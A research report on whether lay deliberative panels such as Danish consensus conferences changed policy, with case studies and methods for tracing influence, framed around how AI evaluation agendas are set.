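# Do Lay Deliberative Panels Change Which AI Risks Get Evaluated?

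## What is a lay deliberative panel, and what would show that it changed an agenda?

A lay deliberative panel is a group of non-specialists who learn about an issue, question experts, discuss it and report joint conclusions. Organisers usually choose the members at least partly by lot, from people who hold no office and belong to none of the interest groups in the dispute. Political scientists call these panels deliberative minipublics. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, trace the idea of decision by randomly drawn citizens to ancient Athens and note that it has returned to favour since the 2010s, with well-known panels in Ireland on abortion and same-sex marriage. Panels almost always produce advice, which the authority that receives it may follow, quote or ignore.

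Lay panels entered technology policy through technology assessment, which studies how a technology may affect health, society, the economy and the environment, usually to advise a parliament or an agency. In an example from Europäische Akademie (2004), a German institute that organised a European project on the subject, an engineer works out how to build a bridge, while a technology assessor asks whether anyone needs a crossing there, whether a ferry would do, and what would follow from each option. In the classic version, which the US Congress adopted in the 1970s with its Office of Technology Assessment, experts described the consequences and politicians made the choices. European institutes came to doubt that these two jobs could be fully separated, because deciding which consequences to study and how much each one matters is partly a question of values. Participatory technology assessment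 gives some of that work to citizens or affected groups. Its critics ask how a handful of citizens can represent everyone else, and whether lay discussion dilutes the science.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to its users and society. It might measure whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, misleads the people who operate it, or leaves users lonelier after months of conversation. Nobody can test for everything, so each developer, evaluator or government body has an evaluation agenda, which is the set of risks it chooses to test and the money, staff and deadlines it gives to each. Drawing up that agenda takes technical knowledge about how likely each harm is and whether it can be measured, but also a view about which harms people mind most. Technology assessors needed the same combination for gene technology,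 which is why the older record of lay panels is relevant to AI.

### The Danish consensus conference, step by step

The consensus conference is the Danish form of panel, in which about 10 to 25 citizens set the questions, hear experts in public and write a report. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes its origin. The Danish parliament founded a Board of Technology in 1985, amid public worry about nuclear energy and other technologies, and asked it to stimulate public debate. The Board borrowed a format from American medicine, where panels of experts had met since 1977 to assess medical technologies, and gave lay citizens the central role. The first Danish conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture.

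The first step is choosing a topic. The Board collects suggestions every year from public bodies, associations and individuals, and occasionally a parliamentary committee requests a conference directly. The Board has found that the format works best when the subject is current, controversial and clearly bounded, and involves a lot of expert knowledge.

Next the organisers appoint an advisory committee, which has eight to ten members according to a guide to the method by Health Canada, the country's health ministry. Its members are usually academics, specialists in public participation and the most impartial experts available, and sometimes include interest groups. The committee defines the broad scope of the debate, decides how to recruit the panel, lists possible witnesses and oversees the briefing material. Much of the framing happens at this stage. Framing is the choice of question, options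 and background information, and it determines what a panel can conclude.

Organisers normally recruit members by stratified random selection, dividing the population into groups, such as by sex, and drawing names at random within each. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) gives the size of a panel in the Danish model as 12 to 16 people. Britain's first national consensus conference, in 1994, had sixteen members, and The Open University's *Consensus conferences* mentions a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer among them. A group this small cannot represent a country statistically. Hendriks argues that its purpose is diversity, which makes members less likely to simply reinforce what they already believed. Members are still partly self-selected, because the people drawn have to agree to give up their time.

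The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends. Members have an information pack to read, and an impartial facilitator, preferably not an expert on the subject, helps them learn about the topic and work as a group. By the end, the members have written the questions for the conference and chosen the witnesses they want from the list. According to Hendriks, citizens find it difficult to choose witnesses, and the organisers usually help. Even so, Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide from a British participation charity, treats the citizens' initiative in defining the key points of the debate as the method's distinguishing feature.

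The standard conference lasts four days, though three-day versions are common. On the first two days the witnesses answer the panel's questions in front of an audience of perhaps fifty to a hundred people, often in a parliament building. Between sessions the panel members withdraw to clear up misunderstandings and prepare further questions. They spend the last two days writing their report and then present it in public to decision-makers. At some conferences the witnesses may reply, and the panel may then revise its report.

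A consensus conference does not force its members to agree. The Danish organisers want to see how close members can come to agreement through discussion, without a majority vote, and panels elsewhere record majority and minority positions. Disagreement can be informative. At a German conference on genetic diagnostics in 2001, all eleven women opposed testing embryos before implantation, and all but one of the men supported it. Hendriks notes that this division had not appeared in any of the expert committees.

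Members give a total of eight days over about three months. Organisers spend six to eighteen months preparing. In 2005, Hendriks put the cost of one conference, including the preparatory weekends, at $70,000 to $200,000, depending on travel and accommodation.

### How other formats differ

The *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, a Belgian manual from the King Baudouin Foundation and viWTA, describes thirteen ways to involve the public, which practitioners adapt freely. Besides the consensus conference, five of these methods are relevant to this report.

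A citizens' jury is about the same size, a dozen to two dozen people, but the organisers usually write its charge and call its witnesses. Planning cells, invented in Germany in the early 1970s, repeat the same four-day programme with about 25 citizens in each cell. Bavaria's ministry for consumer protection commissioned eighteen of them in 2001 and 2002, with 425 people, after the outbreaks of mad cow disease. Members do most of their work in rotating groups of five, and the organisers combine the results into one report. Eight cells with some 200 citizens cost about $180,000 to $240,000 at the time of Hendriks's account, so a planning cell project costs far less per participant than a consensus conference. However, participants have less control, because the commissioning body and the organisers fix the topics and the speakers in advance.

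A citizens' assembly is a larger panel, often of 40 to 150 people, that votes on recommendations. A lottery selects its members to mirror the population. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) puts assemblies on climate policy at about 80 to 200 members, often meeting over several weekends.

A deliberative poll gives a random sample, commonly of several hundred people, the same questionnaire before and after a weekend of briefings and small-group discussion. It measures how individual opinions shift. It is a borderline case of a lay deliberative panel because the participants deliberate but draft no joint conclusions. A wiki-survey is an online poll in which people choose between pairs of statements and can add statements for others to vote on. It falls outside the definition because participants, who can number in the thousands, do not have to read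 a briefing, meet anyone or question an expert.

Who writes the questions may matter more to an evaluation agenda than how many people take part. A panel that writes its own questions can name a risk that no expert had listed, whereas jurors with a fixed charge or poll respondents with a fixed questionnaire can only weigh the risks they are given. Wiki-surveys and consensus conferences both let participants raise new risks, but only consensus conferences also have them learn about the subject.

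### What counts as an impact

Researchers have meant very different things by a panel's consequences. In *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, a literature review, Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) found that some studies followed effects on a national authority, others looked at a regional administration, and others looked at the event's public visibility. They argue that these varied meanings make it hard to draw general lessons.

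The most careful attempt to sort the meanings came from Technology Assessment in Europe: Between Method and Impact (TAMI), a project organised by Europäische Akademie in which the Danish Board and other European institutes took part. It distinguished success, resonance and impact, which people tend to use loosely. Success depends on the observer's expectations, so a client may be delighted with a report that alters nothing. Resonance is any visible reaction, such as a newspaper story or a mention in a debate. Impact is any change in the knowledge, opinions or actions of the relevant actors in a debate on technology. The project crossed these three dimensions of impact with three aspects of a technological issue, giving nine types of impact.

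| Aspect of the issue | Raising knowledge | Forming opinions | Initialising action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological and scientific | Scientific assessment: an overview of options and consequences | Agenda setting: new topics in political or public debate | Reframing: new research or action plans, new policy aims |
| Societal | Social mapping: a clear picture of who disagrees and why | Mediation: self-reflection, trust, a way out of deadlock | New decision-making processes: wider debate, new forms of governance |
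| Policy | Policy analysis: a review of aims and existing policies | Restructured policy debate: broader options, greater legitimacy | Decision: a choice among options, an innovation programme, a law |

The columns run from weaker to stronger effects, but not in order of time, since talks with officials at the start of a project may already change minds. In the TAMI scheme, "agenda setting" means a change in what people discuss. An evaluation agenda consists of tests with budgets and deadlines, so a change in it belongs in the right-hand column, closest to what the scheme calls a new initiative to scrutinise a problem further. A panel could set the agenda in TAMI's sense by getting emotional dependence on chatbots into newspapers and scheduled for debate in a parliament, without any laboratory running an additional test.

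The project's members made only modest claims about the right-hand column. They cited the few earlier studies on the question, which drew on interviews with assessors and their clients. These studies had found that policymakers can be expected to make "conceptual use" of such work, meaning that it changes how they see a problem and what they think is urgent. Policymakers seldom take a report as a direct guide to action. Each assessment is also one of many influences, so its effect on a particular decision is hard to isolate.

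### From receipt to influence

We can judge whether a panel's report was only heard or also had an effect by asking five questions in order. Did the decision-maker receive it? Did anyone respond to it? Did funding or rules change? Did the change last? Would it have happened without the panel?

Receipt cannot always be assumed, because a panel's recommendations may pass through several bodies before they reach the people who can act on them. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) traces the recommendations of forty residents whom the regional parliament of Brussels convened in 2017 to advise on a ten-year mobility plan. A parliamentary commission converted the residents' text into a formal resolution. The full parliament ratified it six months after the panel had finished and invited the mobility minister to discuss it a month later. The administration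 and its consultants worked it into the draft plan only after that. The regional government, which had to ratify the plan, had played no part in organising the panel. Somebody could have dropped or softened a recommendation at any of these stages.

An answer is easier to get from a committed audience, meaning a decision-maker that promises in advance to consider a panel's results and respond, without promising to adopt them. Berlin's government made this promise to a citizens' assembly on climate policy in 2022 and kept it by commenting on every proposal. Danish members of parliament have no duty even to consider a panel's recommendations, although it is commonly believed that they do. But even a minister who responds can thank the members and agree with all their recommendations without changing anything.

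When an authority changes its spending or rules, it gives something up, and the change has to be compared exactly with what the panel proposed. Vrydagh recommends asking whether the authority adopted the panel's goal, its proposed means or only its description of the problem, and whether the result is an abstract principle or a concrete measure. Pfeffer counts an effect as partial if the authority made a proposal less ambitious, blurred its details or adopted only some of its elements. An AI developer that adds a sentence about children's safety to its published principles has changed less than one that assigns two engineers to work on it and sets a date.

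How long a change must last depends on the decision. Pfeffer and his co-authors stopped following the Berlin proposals in February 2023, when an early election led to a complete change of government, so their count covers short-term effects only. Duration matters especially in AI because developers replace their models within months. A test run once on one model provides little information about the next, so a lasting change would need a recurring budget or a standing requirement.

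A panel can pass all four of these tests and still have made no difference, if the authority would have acted the same way without it. In this report, uptake means a match between what a panel recommended and what a decision-maker later did, whatever the cause. Additional influence is the part of uptake that would not have happened without the panel.

### Why matching overstates influence

The usual way to measure a panel's effect is to compare its recommendations with later policy documents and count the matches. Pfeffer cites a review in which 105 of 131 studies had relied on this "congruency" approach. It takes little effort and makes large comparisons possible, but, as Vrydagh points out, it uses correlation between texts as a proxy for causation. Vrydagh (2023), summarising his doctoral thesis, also objects that it treats a panel as though nothing else influenced policy. Decision-makers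 have plans before the panel convenes, and lobbies, parties and expert committees press them throughout. Officials may also influence the recommendations themselves. The Brussels administration presented its main policy directions to the residents' panel, and recommendations made after such a briefing may partly repeat it.

Counting the recommendations that match later policy can overstate a panel's influence. Suppose that a panel makes 20 recommendations on AI testing, and that two years later government policy matches 12 of them, an uptake of 60%. But 7 of the 12 were already in a plan that the ministry had drafted before the panel first met. Another 3 were also demands of stronger actors, such as the parliamentary committee that controls the budget and an alliance of large companies. That leaves 2 of the 20, or 10%, that anyone can plausibly credit to the panel.

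The lower figure is also a judgement, and it could be too low or too high. If the panel was decisive on all 3 of the shared demands, its share would rise to 5 out of 20, or 25%. Some of the 7 planned measures might also have been dropped without public backing. Pfeffer gives the example of a Berlin proposal to halt a highway extension, where the assembly affirmed an existing plan and comparing documents alone could have missed the effect. On the other hand, the 2 remaining recommendations may have had another cause that nobody has found, which would lower the share. Researchers also classify overlap with existing plans differently. Vrydagh's scheme lists it as "continuous influence", while Pfeffer counts it as no impact unless there is evidence that the panel was necessary to the decision. Pfeffer's stricter rule is the right one for judging whether a panel changed an agenda.

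To apply that rule, researchers use process tracing. They follow a single decision through drafts, official replies and interviews, looking for evidence that should exist if the panel caused the decision but not otherwise. Pfeffer and his co-authors first compare the panel's recommendation with policy before and after the panel. They set aside any recommendation that merely repeats existing policy or that no later decision reflects. For the rest, they ask officials and other insiders what would have happened if the panel had never met.

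How much a piece of evidence should count depends on a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the panel caused the decision) ÷ P(evidence, if it did not)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Pfeffer assigns no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Initially, there is a 20% chance that the panel caused a decision, which is odds of 1 to 4. A minister then praises the panel. If ministers do this 90% of the time when a panel caused the decision and 80% of the time when it changed nothing, the ratio is about 1.1 and the chance rises only to 22%. Next, the official who drafted the measure confirms that it would not exist without the panel. If officials in that position say so in 60% of cases where it is true and 5% of cases where it is false, the ratio is 12 and the chance rises to about 77%, or odds of roughly 3.4 to 1.

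Process tracers have names for grades of evidence. Praise and promises are "straws in the wind", or weak evidence. Novelty together with a later change in policy is a "hoop" test, which a claim of influence must pass, though passing proves little. Several credible insiders who independently confirm the same effect are a "smoking gun", which is rare even when the influence was real. Pfeffer and his co-authors also accept valid confirmation from one credible insider as "doubly decisive". This is a weakness in their method, because they also assume that officials have a social incentive to report an impact when asked.

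Berlin's assembly is a real counterpart to the invented panel. The government reported that it had wholly or partly taken up 43 of the assembly's 47 proposals. Pfeffer and his co-authors could credit 2 to the assembly, found that it had contributed to 2 more, and left 4 undecided. Berlin had already agreed on an inner city free of carbon emissions from traffic, but its plans were vague. Firmer steps and timetables followed after the assembly backed the idea, and one insider attributed them to the assembly, though the government refused the proposed date of 2030. On a subsidy for balcony solar panels, an insider said the assembly was necessary but that wider public demand was also a cause, so the researchers recorded a contribution. The 3 shared demands in the invented case presented the same difficulty.

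Europäische Akademie called it naive to expect to trace an assessment's insights all the way to a final decision. The Berlin study suggests that this can be done for single proposals, though with difficulty. The researchers approached 44 experts and received nine responses, which covered 27 of the 47 proposals, and they relied on documents for much of the rest. Tracing changes to an evaluation agenda would require the same kinds of material: the evaluator's list of planned tests, with budgets, from before the panel met; the list from afterwards; and people who worked on both and are willing to explain the difference.

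## Did Danish consensus conferences change research funding and law?

Denmark is the best place to look for a lay panel that changed a decision, because its Board of Technology had close contact with Parliament and ran more than 20 consensus conferences. Parliament made restrictive decisions on two of the technologies that the early panels discussed, and the panels may well have contributed. But the public worries that led the Board to convene the panels were already putting pressure on politicians, and the evidence does not show that Parliament would have decided differently without the panels.

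### Access without authority

The Danish Parliament passed the law creating the Board on 6 June 1985 against the votes of the governing parties, as Bertel Haarder, the minister for education and research, recalled in a debate printed in Folketingstidende (1988), Parliament's official record. The law provided for a permanent secretariat and 15 members, whom various councils and organisations appointed for three years. *Denmark*, a profile by the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies (EPTA), dates the Board's start to 1986.

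The Board was funded through the annual state budget, which for 1988 included 3.3 million kroner for its running costs and 7.8 million for grants. Of the grant money, 6.5 million would have been paid out even without the Board, so only about 4.6 million kroner of the total depended on it. Parliament was already debating a new bill about the Board when Haarder gave these figures in March 1988.

The Board had access to parliament rather than money. Hendriks describes close and regular contact with members of parliament and several parliamentary committees. Parliament's research committee helped to organise the 1989 conference on food irradiation. After a conference, the Board sent members of parliament a report containing the panel's conclusions and the experts' papers, according to an account reproduced by the Co-Intelligence Institute, an American group that promotes public deliberation.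 Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, a study of a later conference on environmental economics, thought that these links made an effect on policy more likely. Lars Klüver, who works at Democracy X, the foundation that succeeded the Board, writes in *The Consensus Conference* (2025) that he knows of no earlier method that made citizens direct advisers to a parliament.

The reports were still only advice, which members of parliament were free to ignore. A democratic reason for this is that voters can remove a member who makes a bad decision about gene technology, but not the fourteen citizens on a panel. Parliament was well placed to hear the panels but had not promised to respond. A committee that helped organise a conference came closer to making that promise.

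### Gene technology in 1987

The Board's first panel, in 1987, considered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. Of all the Danish outcomes, this one most resembles a change in what gets evaluated, because it concerned which research the state would fund.

Parliament was shaping a national biotechnology programme that same spring. Universities, government institutes and private companies would work together in research centres. They would compete for money, and the research councils would judge the scientific quality of their applications. At the programme's final reading on 21 May 1987, Jytte Hilden complained that the minister had opened and closed applications before Parliament had seen the proposal (Folketingstidende, 1987). She argued that many researchers must now feel cheated because members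 were changing the terms. Members wanted the money to also support work that mattered to society but had no direct commercial value, and they had added wording on ecological research, developing countries and the chemical industry.

The panel's report could have affected the programme's content only if it reached members before 21 May; after that, it could only have affected how the money was spent. Even if it arrived in time, members were already making their own changes to the government's plan, and they may have left out animals for the same reasons they added ecology.

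Other pressures had built up well before the panel met. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, describes a heated public debate in the mid-1980s, to which Parliament responded in 1986 with a law that virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported that the environment minister could approve a release only "in special cases", and called the law unique because Denmark had put its rules into an act of Parliament. At the bill's first reading, also printed in Folketingstidende, a speaker noted broad agreement that it should pass and explained that everything in it rested on approval, both for releases into nature and for production, "including plants and animals". Danish politicians had therefore singled out animals as needing special permission a year before any panel discussed them.

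However, the 1986 law does not fully explain the funding decision. It controlled how companies and researchers could use gene technology but did not settle whether the state should pay for research on animals. Refusing the money was a further step, which the panel may have prompted. But a single cause could explain the whole sequence. A parliament that distrusted gene technology, and that had set up a technology board over the government's objections, might have refused to fund animal research even without a panel.

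Members also used the programme to pay for public discussion. An amendment in the committee's report, in Folketingstidende, gave the Board 3 million kroner in 1987 for public information and technology assessment, a large sum for such a small body. Toft explains that Parliament funded an information campaign from 1987 to 1990 because a law could not create public trust by itself. The politicians who received the panel's advice were also paying for more work of the same kind. They therefore probably read the panel's report, but the funding also suggests that they already shared some of its concerns.

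The 1987 decision is a good candidate for additional influence, but establishing that influence would require drafts of the programme from before and after the panel reported.

It is also unclear how long the restrictive approach lasted. Denmark relaxed its ban on releases in 1991, after a European directive on biotechnology. In November 1992 the Board convened another panel, on "technological animals". Its members found it entirely unacceptable to engineer new kinds of pets but thought it ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. This position was more selective than refusing to fund any animal gene technology. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, argued that such panels have "large political credibility" that no single academic can get. If he is right, politicians have a reason to listen to panels, but a panel can be credible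 without changing the law.

### Food irradiation in 1989

Food irradiation uses ionising radiation to kill insects and microbes and slow spoilage. A lay panel considered it from 22 to 24 May 1989 at Christiansborg, the seat of the Danish Parliament. Parliament decided on a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to it in the following years.

This is the strongest of the Danish cases in two respects. A parliamentary committee had helped organise the conference, so Parliament could hardly have missed the report, and the policy lasted. It is harder to know what Parliament would have done without the conference. Britain was cautious too, although its government had accepted expert advice in early 1988 that irradiated food was safe under prescribed conditions. In February 1989 a health minister told the House of Commons that the general prohibition would stay until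 advice on controls arrived (Hansard, 1989). Britain did not hold its first national consensus conference until 1994. A government could therefore keep irradiated food off the market, at least for a time, without hearing from a lay panel, even when its own experts were in favour.

European politics may also have helped the Danish policy last. The European Commission proposed common rules on irradiation in 1988, but governments and the European Parliament did not settle their differences until December 1998, as Nuclear Monitor's *EU* (1998) reported. For most of a decade, Denmark faced no common European list of foods that could be irradiated.

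The exception for spices could help settle whether the panel had influence. If the panel proposed it and no earlier official draft contained it, the match would be strong evidence of influence, because two groups are unlikely to arrive at such a specific detail independently. The match would be very weak evidence if Danish rules already treated spices differently.

### The human genome and gene therapy

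The Board, then called Teknologinævnet in Danish, held its conference on mapping the human genome at Christiansborg from 1 to 3 November 1989. The panel had to consider how society should apply the new knowledge, and Teknologinævnet's *Consensus Conference on the Application of Knowledge* (1989) set out the panel's conclusions in 32 pages. The document is not evidence that anyone acted on them.

The 1995 conference on gene therapy, which treats disease by transferring genetic material into a patient's cells, was more directly connected to a pending decision. Researchers had first tested the technique on humans in 1990 and expected to run more than 100 tests in 1995. The panel, which had eleven members according to Participedia, an online database of public participation, met in Copenhagen from 22 to 25 September. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995)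 lists the questions behind the event: whether the methods were free of risk, whether future generations could inherit the alterations, what treatment would cost, how the health service should set priorities, and how people would come to see themselves and their illnesses if doctors could keep repairing the body. The Board also wanted the citizens' view on whether Denmark should allow the treatment.

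Experts told the panel that medical treatments could not be patented and cited Danish patent practice. An answer like this can make a recommendation look unnecessary, so it may influence a report without anyone arguing against the recommendation.

The Board's project manager wrote in October 1995 that the panel had contributed to public debate and to "the upcoming decisions on gene therapy" in Parliament and in research. Those decisions had not yet been made, so he could only have meant that the panel had given politicians and researchers more material to consider.

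### What members of parliament could tell Joss

The main study of the conferences' effects is Joss (1998), *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. Joss surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, which could show how widely they knew of and valued the conferences. He also interviewed members in depth, which could reveal how they had used the conference reports in their work. Finally, he reported a representative opinion poll that tested whether the public was aware of the conferences.

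Joss's overall conclusion was favourable. As Hendriks summarises it, the Board's links with Parliament had enabled some conferences to lead to new laws or amendments to existing ones. In the poll, 17% of 1,000 respondents (with a margin of error of just over two percentage points) had heard of the conferences and could name several of the topics, a respectable result for a small public body. The conferences reached the public mainly through the media, often with more than a hundred press clippings each, and also through local and regional debates. Joss still worried that their fairly rigid format might fail to connect with wider public debate, and that people might see them as one more remote administrative institution.

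However, reports from members of parliament cannot establish that a conference changed what would have happened anyway. A member who already opposed animal gene technology before the 1987 conference and one whom the panel persuaded could both truthfully call its report useful. A member may also remember that a law followed a conference and assume that the conference caused it. Nobody who voted on a bill could observe how the vote would have gone without the panel. Postal surveys add another problem, because members who care about technology policy have more reason to reply than those who discarded the panel's report. Interviews are more informative when the member drafted the measure and can point to a clause that changed.

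Joss concluded that public participation should help elected institutions assess technology, and he did not present the conferences as a replacement for those institutions' decisions. He also concluded that participation is more likely to be effective where it relates to a strong and articulate civil society. This makes the Danish results harder to interpret, because where civil society is strong, farmers' groups, environmental organisations and patients' associations also press their views on politicians directly. Panels may therefore look most influential where Parliament had the most other reasons to act. The Board also gave members of Parliament another source on public opinion by publishing survey reports on attitudes to gene technology in 1989 and 1990.

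### Reputation and record

By the 2000s, the conferences were credited abroad with much more influence than the record could support. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that Danish parliamentary discussion routinely drew on their findings, and that they had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions". Horst and Irwin (2010) quote and reject this praise in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*. They looked closely at Danish practice and found it "very hard" to identify conference recommendations that had gone directly into public policy. They add that the Board may have had wider influence through its other activities.

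Joss's conclusion is closer to Horst and Irwin's than it seems. A conference can prompt a committee to reopen a law even if none of the conference's recommendations appears in the new text. Horst and Irwin looked for recommendations that were adopted into policy, which is a stricter test. Their test is better for funding and regulation, where the details determine who gets money and what is allowed, but it would miss a panel whose main effect was to get a committee to take up a subject.

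Some conferences led to little or nothing in policy, as Hendriks notes. At the 1999 conference on genetically modified food, a 14-member panel met from 12 to 15 March and rejected a complete ban in favour of very strict regulation. The panel wanted controls on risks to health and the environment, full information for consumers, limits on monopolies, and access to modified plants for developing countries. It also asked for more public research funding, so that the authorities who approved and inspected these foods would know as much as the manufacturers did. Gakhal and Chen (2020), in *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*, report that there is no information on how public policy took up any of this. Their database entry still marks the conference as having evidence of impact, because it counts changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as impact.

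Expert advice did not necessarily have more influence. Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert committee that Parliament set up in 1987 to advise on new health technologies, often failed to agree on controversial questions. When it did agree, according to Horst and Irwin, policymakers usually disregarded its recommendations. Danish politicians may have treated most outside advice as optional, so a weak record for lay panels does not show that Parliament ignored them because they were lay.

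Horst and Irwin propose a different standard of success. They connect the conferences to the nineteenth-century priest and poet N.F.S. Grundtvig, who believed that ordinary people held practical knowledge about living together that scholars lacked. In their view, the conferences mattered because they put into practice a national ideal in which citizens question experts and decide together for the common good. This benefit is separate from any effect on law or research funding, which would explain why Danes might value a conference that changed neither.

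### The end of the Board

In his 2002 New Year's speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked expert committees as "state authorised arbiters of taste" that threatened free popular debate. Three weeks later the government published a list of committees to close, which included the Board even though its best-known method gave citizens the final say. The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin were writing, its most recent consensus conference was in 2005, as part of a European project with outside funding, and it had no plans for another.

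The government dissolved the Board in 2011, according to Gakhal and Chen, and EPTA dates the repeal of its law to 2012. The organisation carried on as a private foundation, merged with another Danish participation group in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. It still works on participatory technology assessment and often involves members of parliament in its projects, but it has lost its statutory position and the budget that came with it. The parties that founded the Board had been able to outvote the government of the day, but the Board's close contact with Parliament did not save it once a majority no longer wanted to fund it.

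The format has outlasted the institution, and researchers still assess it. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, an evaluation by Tanja Perko of the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, examines its strengths and limitations against more than a dozen criteria. Effectiveness and impact together form one criterion, and others include transparency, equal opportunity, constructive deliberation, what participants learn, timing, institutional commitment and cost. Perko is right to keep these apart, because a conference can be open, fair and well run and still report after the vote. Institutional commitment matters especially in the Danish case, because citizens can follow the same procedure today as in 1989 even if no parliamentary committee is waiting for their report.

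## Did panels have the same effect in other countries?

Panels outside Denmark usually had weaker links to decision-makers than the Danish ones, and researchers have not clearly shown that any of the panels described here changed a policy. The most useful evidence comes from a European project that compared how a dozen governments and international bodies dealt with the same technology. In all three countries that held a panel, policy matched the panel's advice, but researchers could not attribute the match to the panels.

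*Local steps in an international career* (Seifert, 2006) lists 33 Danish-style conferences held in other countries between 1993 and 2005. Of these, 58% were about biotechnology, compared with about 22% in Denmark. Seifert connects this with the public conflicts over biotechnology at the time. Many authorities abroad therefore adopted the format when public opinion had become an obstacle to a policy they supported, so they had little reason to let a panel change that policy.

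### Who convened the panels, and who was listening

Staff at London's Science Museum proposed the British conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, and a public research council for the biological sciences paid for it. Levidow recounts in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* (2009) that the council was reluctant until the organisers chose genetically modified (GM) crops, then the least contentious branch of the subject. Civil servants objected that there was no policy debate on GM crops for a panel to inform, and Parliament had no pending decision on them.

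The panel asked for compulsory labelling of GM food, opposed any extension of patent rights and thought British regulation was strict but could be improved. The organisers described this as "qualified support" for plant biotechnology, while a campaign group published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?". Environment Ministry officials used the report to defend their rules against industry and other ministries, who wanted looser ones. Counting adopted recommendations would miss an effect like this, because successfully defending an existing rule produces no visible change. But the officials already wanted to keep their rules, and the panel only gave them another argument.

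The first American panel met at Tufts University in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the Massachusetts Foundation for the Humanities and three partner institutions sponsored it as a pilot. They wanted its fifteen members to "develop and publicize informed judgments", which was aimed more at the public than at any agency with a decision to make. In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Sclove regretted that the organisers had to leave out the session in which a Danish panel questions all the experts together. He thought members learn a lot from playing the experts off against one another.

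Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, assessed the event's "actual impact" separately from its "impact on general thinking", and added two other kinds of impact. A pilot addressed to the public at large was unlikely to have much "actual impact".

In March 1999, the same month as the Danish panel on GM food, a panel of fourteen Australians discussed gene technology in the food chain. Hendriks quotes an ethicist, Father Des Coates, who told them at the close that "you have brought about change". No government had yet had time to act on their report, so his remark is at most weak evidence that the panel had an effect. Australia later consulted the public on transplanting animal organs into people and adopted a five-year moratorium. This shows that Australian authorities were willing to consult the public, but it is not evidence that the 1999 panel influenced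 food policy.

Austria's 2003 conference on genetic data had very little connection to policy. The Austrian Council for research and technology, a powerful advisory body that the government had set up in 2000, paid for it as one of 40 projects in a campaign to improve the image of science. The public relations agency that ran the conference had never organised one like it and wanted the experience for future business. The planners rejected nuclear energy, traffic and stem cells as too controversial and chose genetic data, even though no decision on it was pending.

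The organisers invited 4,000 people at random, of whom 105 applied and 12 took part. The panel's recommendations included psychological counselling for patients with a grave diagnosis, strict data protection and a lower age limit for voluntary genetic tests. The chairman of Parliament accepted the recommendations and promised to pass them on, but Seifert found that members never mentioned them. The panel might have affected a law on reproductive medicine that was about to be amended, but the organisers and the panel had left the relevant topics, such as stem cell research, off the agenda.

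Also in 2003, the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate that its biotechnology commission had recommended. More than 20,000 people came to several hundred open meetings. The organisers wanted to gauge opinion rather than have participants work out a joint view, so GM Nation? was not a lay deliberative panel in the sense used here. It did include closed focus groups, for which the organisers screened candidates to keep out activists.

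Two years earlier, in *Open Channels*, a report for Parliament's science office, Kass (2001) had written that successful public dialogue needs, among other things, high-level commitment and clear ways to show how the dialogue informed decisions. For GM Nation? the government promised only "to take public opinion into account as far as possible". Most participants were critical of GM crops or sceptical about them, and an industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the meetings. The government had also ordered a scientific review, an economic review and field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. A later decision on GM crops can't be credited to the debate without ruling out the influence of all three, and of years of protest.

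Levidow studied exercises on farm biotechnology in several countries, including France's 1998 citizens' conference. He concluded that the exercises made governments somewhat more answerable for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the decision to promote them.

### Sixteen exercises compared

The first large comparison was EUROPTA (European Participatory Technology Assessment), which ran from March 1998 to December 1999. The Danish Board of Technology's *EUROPTA Project* explains that the partners first agreed on a common research framework so that they could compare their case studies. These covered 16 exercises in Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Partizipative Methoden der Technikfolgen-Abschätzung und Technologiepolitik*. Levidow, summarising a chapter by Danielle Bütschi and Michael Nentwich,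 reports that such exercises rarely have a demonstrable impact on political decisions.

The finding is more credible because the Danish Board, which coordinated EUROPTA, had reason to hope for a better result. However, the exercises may still have had an impact that nobody can demonstrate, and the partners asked for better tools to evaluate impact. The 16 exercises also differed in subject, method and country. If a Danish panel on one technology did better than an Austrian panel on another, the comparison would not show whether the country or the technology was responsible.

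### One technology, twelve cases

CIT-PART, a project funded by the European Commission from 2009 to 2012, dealt with this problem by studying a single technology. Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of cells, tissues or organs from one species to another, mostly from pigs to people. In the 1990s it seemed to offer a solution to the shortage of human organs, but an animal virus might infect a patient and then spread to other people. Many governments had to decide within a few years whether to allow trials on patients.

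CIT-PART's researchers interviewed 135 policymakers, experts and others across twelve cases, which covered eight European countries or bodies within them, Canada and international organisations. The *Project Final Report* classifies the policies of the early 2000s. Only three of the twelve had held an official participatory assessment.

| Policy on trials in patients | Participatory assessment | No official participatory assessment |
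|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal moratorium | Canada, Netherlands | Denmark, Sweden |
| Allowed with approval | Switzerland | Britain, Italy, Latvia, European Commission, OECD, Holy See |
| Wait and see | None | Austria |

Two of the three countries with a participatory assessment had a moratorium, compared with two of the nine other cases. This is only weak evidence that panels make policy more cautious, because the sample is so small. Assigning the four moratoria at random among the twelve cases would put at least two of them in the countries with assessments about 24% of the time.

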